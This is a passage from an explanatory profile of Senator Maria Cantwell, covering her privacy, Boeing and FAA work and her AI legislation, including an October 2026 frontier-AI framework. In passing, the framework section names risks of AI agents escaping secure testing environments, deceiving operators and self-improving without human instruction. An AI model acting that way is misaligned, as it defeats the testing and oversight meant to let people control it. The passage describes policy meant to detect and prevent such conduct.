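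She answered that a right is worth little if people cannot enforce it, and that a federal law should not replace stronger state protections with weak ones. The 2024 draft gives her position some support, because it contained much of the enforcement that the earlier bill lacked. She was also not the only obstacle in 2022. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi said that September that the bill did not match California's protections, and she never brought it to a vote. Even so, the critics seem to have the stronger argument about timing. Cantwell's refusal removed much of the pressure on Pelosi, and better terms were of little use once the Republicans who might have voted for them had gone.

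### Boeing and aviation safety

Boeing employs more than 60,000 people in Washington State. Cantwell has often fought for the company's commercial interests, most visibly in 2014 and 2015, when she was a leading defender of the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency whose loans and guarantees helped foreign airlines buy Boeing aircraft. On the Commerce Committee, she also oversees the agency that regulates Boeing.

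Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor led the flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Investigators found that Boeing had withheld important information about the software from the FAA, which delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's employees. The arrangement means the agency doesn't have to match Boeing's engineering staff, but the employees who do the checks depend on Boeing for pay and promotion.

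Cantwell and Wicker negotiated the Senate side of a reform law that Congress passed in December 2020. The law still lets manufacturers' employees act on the FAA's behalf, but the agency now approves each of them and can fine a manufacturer that interferes with their work. Companies must disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA, and their workers have whistleblower protection. The law also set up a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. A year later, Cantwell's staff published a report based on interviews with aviation whistleblowers, including some from Boeing.

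The hardest test of her independence came in 2022. Under the reform law, any airliner certified after December 27 that year needed a modern system for alerting the crew to problems. Two new versions of the MAX lacked one and were behind schedule, and Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, said the company might cancel the larger of them. Cantwell brokered a compromise that exempted both. In exchange, Boeing had to add another check on the sensor readings and a way to silence false stall warnings, and airlines had to fit these to the MAX planes already in service. Families of people who died in the crashes opposed any exemption. The upgrades directly addressed what had gone wrong in the two accidents and covered far more aircraft than the original deadline would have. But Boeing could keep selling the two new versions without the alerting system that Congress had required two years earlier.

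In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX 9 after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Cantwell wrote to the FAA that she had asked it a year earlier for a special audit of Boeing's production, and that it had told her none was necessary. In February the expert panel reported a disconnect on safety between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company, and she called its members to testify in April. The FAA's head appeared before her committee in June. That month the Senate's investigations subcommittee questioned Calhoun in public, although Boeing fell within her committee's jurisdiction.

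Her committee was meanwhile working on the wider FAA bill. She had planned a markup for June 2023, but a dispute over how much simulator time should count toward the 1,500 flying hours that airline pilots need delayed it until February 2024. Congress kept the agency running with short extensions. The final law, which passed the Senate 88–4 in May, authorized more than $105 billion over five years and did not change the training rule. It required the FAA to hire as many air traffic controllers as it could train, and airlines to refund passengers automatically for canceled flights. It also extended cockpit voice recordings from two hours to 25. Investigators of the Portland accident had no recording because the device had recorded over it.

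Cantwell's record on Boeing is tougher than one might expect from a senator whose state has the company's main factories. She pushed the FAA to supervise Boeing more closely before the Portland accident made that popular. When a safety rule threatened to stop Boeing from selling a plane, she was more cautious and looked for terms the company could meet.

### The loss of the chair and the 2026 election

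Cantwell won a fifth term in November 2024, but Republicans took the Senate in the same election, and Cruz replaced her as chair in January 2025. Democrats won the Senate back on November 3, 2026. A month later, the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026) put their new majority at 56 seats.

Before the election, Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) mentioned her "potential return to the chair" if Democrats won. She is the committee's senior Democrat in practice, and Jenner & Block note that seniority has historically counted most in choosing chairs, alongside party rules and internal votes. But as of December 5, 2026, her return in January 2027 was unconfirmed. Schumer's list of party posts named no committee chairs. Oregon Public Broadcasting's *6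 PNW lawmakers could gain powerful positions as Democrats flip Congress* (2026) said the day after the election that it was unclear exactly who would get which role.

If she returns as chair, she could schedule the hearings she now has to request and decide when the committee votes on President Trump's nominees to the agencies it oversees. Her bills would still have to get past a filibuster and a possible veto. The subpoena rule would also constrain her, since a Republican ranking member could object and other Republicans could stay away from the vote. The committee can rewrite that rule in January, when Democrats would have to decide whether they want the power Cruz sought in 2025.

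## Her legislation and proposals on artificial intelligence

Cantwell introduced her first bill on artificial intelligence, the FUTURE of AI Act, in December 2017, while she was the senior Democrat on the Energy Committee. She wrote it with Todd Young, later her partner on the CHIPS and Science Act. The bill would have set up a committee of 19 outside experts to advise the Commerce Department on how AI might affect jobs, competitiveness, privacy and civil rights. It imposed no duties on AI companies and never left committee. Congress created a similar body, the National AI Advisory Committee, in the defense law of January 2021.

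### A permanent home for AI testing

In late 2023 the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST to test advanced models and work out how to measure their risks. Because the institute had been created by executive action alone, a later administration could close it or change its purpose without Congress's approval. In April 2024 Cantwell introduced her next large AI bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, to write the institute into law. She introduced it with Young, Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper and Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn.

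That would have given the institute duties that only another law could remove and a stronger claim to annual funding, though not a guarantee of it. Later events show why the sponsors wanted this. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness.

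The standards in the bill were voluntary. The institute would work with companies and researchers on common methods for testing models, but developers could ignore them without breaking any law. Voluntary standards can still acquire some force if government buyers ask for them, or if a court treats them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

The bill's testbeds were facilities at the Energy Department's national laboratories where researchers could try out AI systems under controlled conditions. The laboratories have supercomputers and staff with security clearances, which help in testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon. Much of the program did not concern AI's dangers. The sponsors also wanted the laboratories to use AI to discover new materials, and they added prize competitions and public datasets.

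The Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, when Cantwell was chair. *AI Primer for Congress Congressional Committees* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, lists authorizing the AI Safety Institute among the committee's main actions on AI. In October 2024, more than 60 companies and organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged Congress to make the AI Safety Institute permanent before the end of the year. Neither chamber voted on the bill, and it lapsed in January 2025.

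The same four senators reintroduced their bill in 2026, as announced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*. This time Young was the lead sponsor of the bill, S. 3952. It authorizes the office under its new name, CAISI, and according to the committee it keeps the voluntary standards and laboratory testbeds. The bill had not become law when Cantwell published a much stricter plan that October.

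Her other AI bills were narrower. She and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, proposed AI training for small businesses and National Science Foundation scholarships for studying AI. In July 2024, she introduced the COPIED Act with Blackburn and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. Under the bill, NIST would develop guidelines for content provenance records, which are attached to a picture, recording or text and show where it came from and whether AI made or altered it. The bill would prohibit people from removing these records and companies from training AI on protected work without the owner's consent.

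At her privacy hearing that month, Cantwell described scammers who clone a relative's voice and call to ask for money (*Cantwell Opening Remarks at Hearing on AI's Acceleration*). Provenance records would do little against that crime, because fraudulent calls carry no label, but they are more useful to artists and news organizations. The senators reintroduced the bill in 2025, and it again did not pass.

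### The state AI law moratorium

While Congress passed none of this, states wrote their own AI laws. In May 2025 House Republicans added a provision to their main tax and budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models or automated decisions. The House passed the bill by one vote.

Senate rules protect a budget bill from a filibuster, but only if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue. Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition for receiving money from a new $500 million fund. A state that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Cantwell argued that the wording also endangered states' shares of an existing $42 billion program to extend broadband, which Cruz denied.

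Blackburn was uneasy for a different reason. The moratorium threatened a Tennessee law that protected musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name or likeness. But a law lost its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a company could make that argument against almost any rule that required it to change a product. Cantwell rejected the deal in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, saying it left children and consumers unprotected.

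Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had an amendment ready to delete the whole provision. On the evening of June 30, Blackburn abandoned her agreement with Cruz and offered her own amendment to delete it, with support from Cantwell, Markey and Maine Republican Susan Collins. The Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment 99–1 early the next morning, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

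Cantwell's office says she led the fight against the moratorium, and she did lead it among Democrats. AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) calls her the party's lead negotiator on AI both times Republicans tried to override state laws in 2025, and her warning about broadband money gave rural states a practical reason to object. But there were only 47 Democrats, and deleting the provision took at least four Republicans. Blackburn's change of mind, hours before the vote, mattered more than anything a Democrat could do at that stage. Seventeen Republican governors and many Republican attorneys general had also opposed the moratorium, which gave Blackburn political cover. The final margin exaggerates the agreement in the Senate, since Cruz also voted to delete the provision once he knew he had lost.

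Companies that sell one product across the country may have to satisfy dozens of state laws, which a small developer can less easily afford to do than Google. Supporters quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee said that ending these "inconsistent and conflicting" rules would encourage investment and help the United States beat China. In the autumn of 2026, Cruz was still telling reporters that a federal standard must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", according to Roll Call.

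The complaint about conflicting state laws is reasonable, but it is a better argument for replacing them with a federal law than for having no law. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the moratorium unprecedented in substance and scope because it came with no federal AI policy to replace the state laws. It accepted that preemption can be a legitimate way to deregulate, citing the 1978 law that stopped states from controlling airline fares and routes. Congress already understood the airline industry when it passed that law. LawAI compared deciding in advance who should regulate a new technology to furnishing an office building before anyone has drawn up its plans.

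Republican leaders failed to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill late in 2025. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override state rules, with an exception for child safety that did not apply to the lawsuits or the funding. At a Commerce Committee hearing in January 2026, Cantwell said, "We cannot tell states to stand down from protecting their kids," as quoted in Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*.

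She was more conciliatory in March, after the White House published its outline for a national law. In a statement to AI & Tech Brief, she said the outline identified "key areas to address" and that she was committed to a federal standard. She had already met Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to discuss it. Her willingness to talk mattered because Republicans needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate, but she did not endorse any of the outline's provisions.

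### The six principles of October 2026

On October 7, 2026, Cantwell published her own plan for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists six principles:

- enforceable federal safety standards for developing and deploying frontier AI
- continuous testing, review and auditing against those standards
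- disclosure, oversight and consequences for developers
- partnerships between government and industry for the public good
- protections for children, support for workers and human oversight of consequential decisions
- American leadership of international cooperation on common standards.

Suppose that a company has trained a new model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Under the framework, it would go through roughly the following process:

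1. **Standards.** NIST, working with other agencies, would set measurable requirements for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. They would cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of human control, and AI agents that escape a secure testing environment. This model's hacking ability would bring closer review.
2. **Testing.** Government and independent experts would test it. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that weapons risks might call for national security specialists, while an outside group might be better at finding out whether an AI agent deceives its operators.
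3. **Audit.** An independent auditor would check the model against the standards. The company should not release it until the audit confirmed that it met them.
4. **Disclosure.** The company would tell the public about the potential risks and what it had done to reduce them.
5. **Incident reports.** Testing would continue, and the company would have to report safety incidents. These include "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

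Models that anyone can download would have specialized standards. These models are difficult for any such system to handle because a company cannot recall a model once people have copied it. An audit before release therefore matters most for these models, and monitoring afterwards is less useful.

An audit before release also comes late for dangers from internal use, since a company can use a powerful model for months, including to build its successor, before any customer sees it. Cantwell's plan partly addresses this because its standards apply to development as well as deployment, and reports of unsafe self-improvement would cover events inside the company. How much access testers would have at that stage will depend on the text of a bill.

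There was no such text in October. The aide said that the framework could become more than one bill and that the sponsors would negotiate how to enforce it, possibly with civil or criminal penalties. The section on standards refers to systems that "could cause catastrophic harm" but gives no threshold for identifying them. Congress would also have to decide who chooses and pays the auditors. Cantwell's committee has seen this problem at Boeing, which paid the people who checked its aircraft on the government's behalf. NIST writes standards but has little experience enforcing them, so it would need new powers or another agency would have to enforce them.

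The six principles do not include preemption of state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it overrode state laws. California already requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. If a federal rule were added, a company could end up reporting the same incident three times.

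Cantwell's public statements leave her room to bargain over federal preemption of state AI laws. She opposed stopping state enforcement when Congress had no replacement, but she has also said the country needs a federal standard. In the 2024 privacy negotiations, she accepted broad preemption in return for stronger enforcement. She might make a similar trade on AI, but she has not said which state laws she would give up or for what. Cruz has said he wants a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, which is at least close to her idea of independent audits. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on a separate AI bill in October, and Cantwell was not part of those talks.

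### From voluntary to mandatory

| | Future of AI Innovation Act (2026 version) | Framework of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Voluntary | Enforceable |
| Testing | Testbeds at national laboratories | Continuous testing by government and outside experts |
| Release of a model | No federal condition | After an independent audit |
| Safety incidents | No duty to report | Mandatory reports |
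| Form | A bill with sponsors from both parties | Principles without legislative text |

In May 2025, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, Cantwell wanted the government to help American AI spread around the world faster. "Let's allow these people to do what they do best," she said, according to the committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*.

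By September 2026 she was warning about "swarms" of autonomous AI and said Congress had "lost three years" on independent safety testing. In *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI 'swarms'*, Schlosser (2026) connects her remarks to recent security breaches and to alarm within the industry. A model that answers questions does harm mainly when a person misuses the answer, but large numbers of agents acting by themselves can do damage before anyone notices, so it makes sense to ask for the tests in advance. A developer racing its competitors also has a reason to cut short any voluntary test.

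The politics had also changed. The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026) describes the framework as a bet that public anxiety and calls from parts of the industry would push Congress to act. Mandatory audits would have had little chance in 2024, when even a voluntary bill with industry support did not reach the floor.

Her complaint about lost years is fair to Congress as a whole but a little generous to herself, because she chaired the responsible committee for more than a year of that time. If her bill had passed, the government would have had a more secure testing office, but any company could still have refused the tests. The bill would also have given NIST two more years of practice at measuring the risks it would now have to write rules for.

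### China and cyber defense

Cantwell and 16 colleagues made a more specific proposal on international cooperation, the subject of the sixth principle, in a letter to Trump. They asked him to negotiate a formal agreement with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

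This is compatible with her demand that the Commerce Department keep advanced chips away from China if she thinks a lead in computing power gives the United States something to bargain with. The two positions still conflict somewhat, since China may see the chip controls as a reason not to negotiate. Each side would also need a way to verify that the other was keeping an agreement, which is much harder with software than with missiles.

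Under the framework, government and industry would work together on "defensive AI" to protect against AI-powered cyberattacks. Federal agencies would help state and local governments defend critical infrastructure and essential services. This would appeal to a small water utility, which faces the same attack tools as a bank but has far fewer people to stop them.

### Who should handle AI in the Senate?

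Several Democrats doubted that the existing committees could keep up with AI. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Thune and Schumer after a former Anthropic researcher warned of a rush to build AI that can improve itself, according to *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office. Gallego wanted a select committee, which the Senate sets up for a particular subject, to start work in January 2027. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also called for a select committee, to coordinate AI policy, as Keith (2026) reported on September 29 in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*.

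After the November election the idea became part of the contest for the Democratic leadership between Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Hickenlooper, who had sponsored both versions of Cantwell's testing bill, wrote to the two men on November 19. In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he said that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked for a plan from the first day of the new Congress. He wanted strong third-party evaluation of AI and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement. Such a ban would go further than Cantwell's proposal for heightened review and incident reports. He also proposed a select committee to "complement the work of our other relevant committees". The next day the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described a debate among Senate Democrats over how to establish guardrails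 quickly.

Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reported that Van Hollen instead favored a joint committee of both chambers and stronger oversight by existing committees. His plan also called for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and for making developers liable for the risks they create. His position on testing was similar to Hickenlooper's and Cantwell's.

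The effect on Cantwell would depend on the new committee's powers. The Senate's Intelligence Committee is a select committee that can write bills and send them to the floor, while its Special Committee on Aging can only hold hearings and investigate. An AI committee without power over bills would compete with Commerce for witnesses and attention but leave it in charge of the legislation. If senators gave the new committee that power, Cantwell could return as chair of Commerce but no longer control the markup of her own framework. A select committee might save time by bringing together senators from Commerce, Judiciary, Armed Services and Intelligence, which all have some claim to AI. But it would first need members, staff and rules, which Commerce already has.
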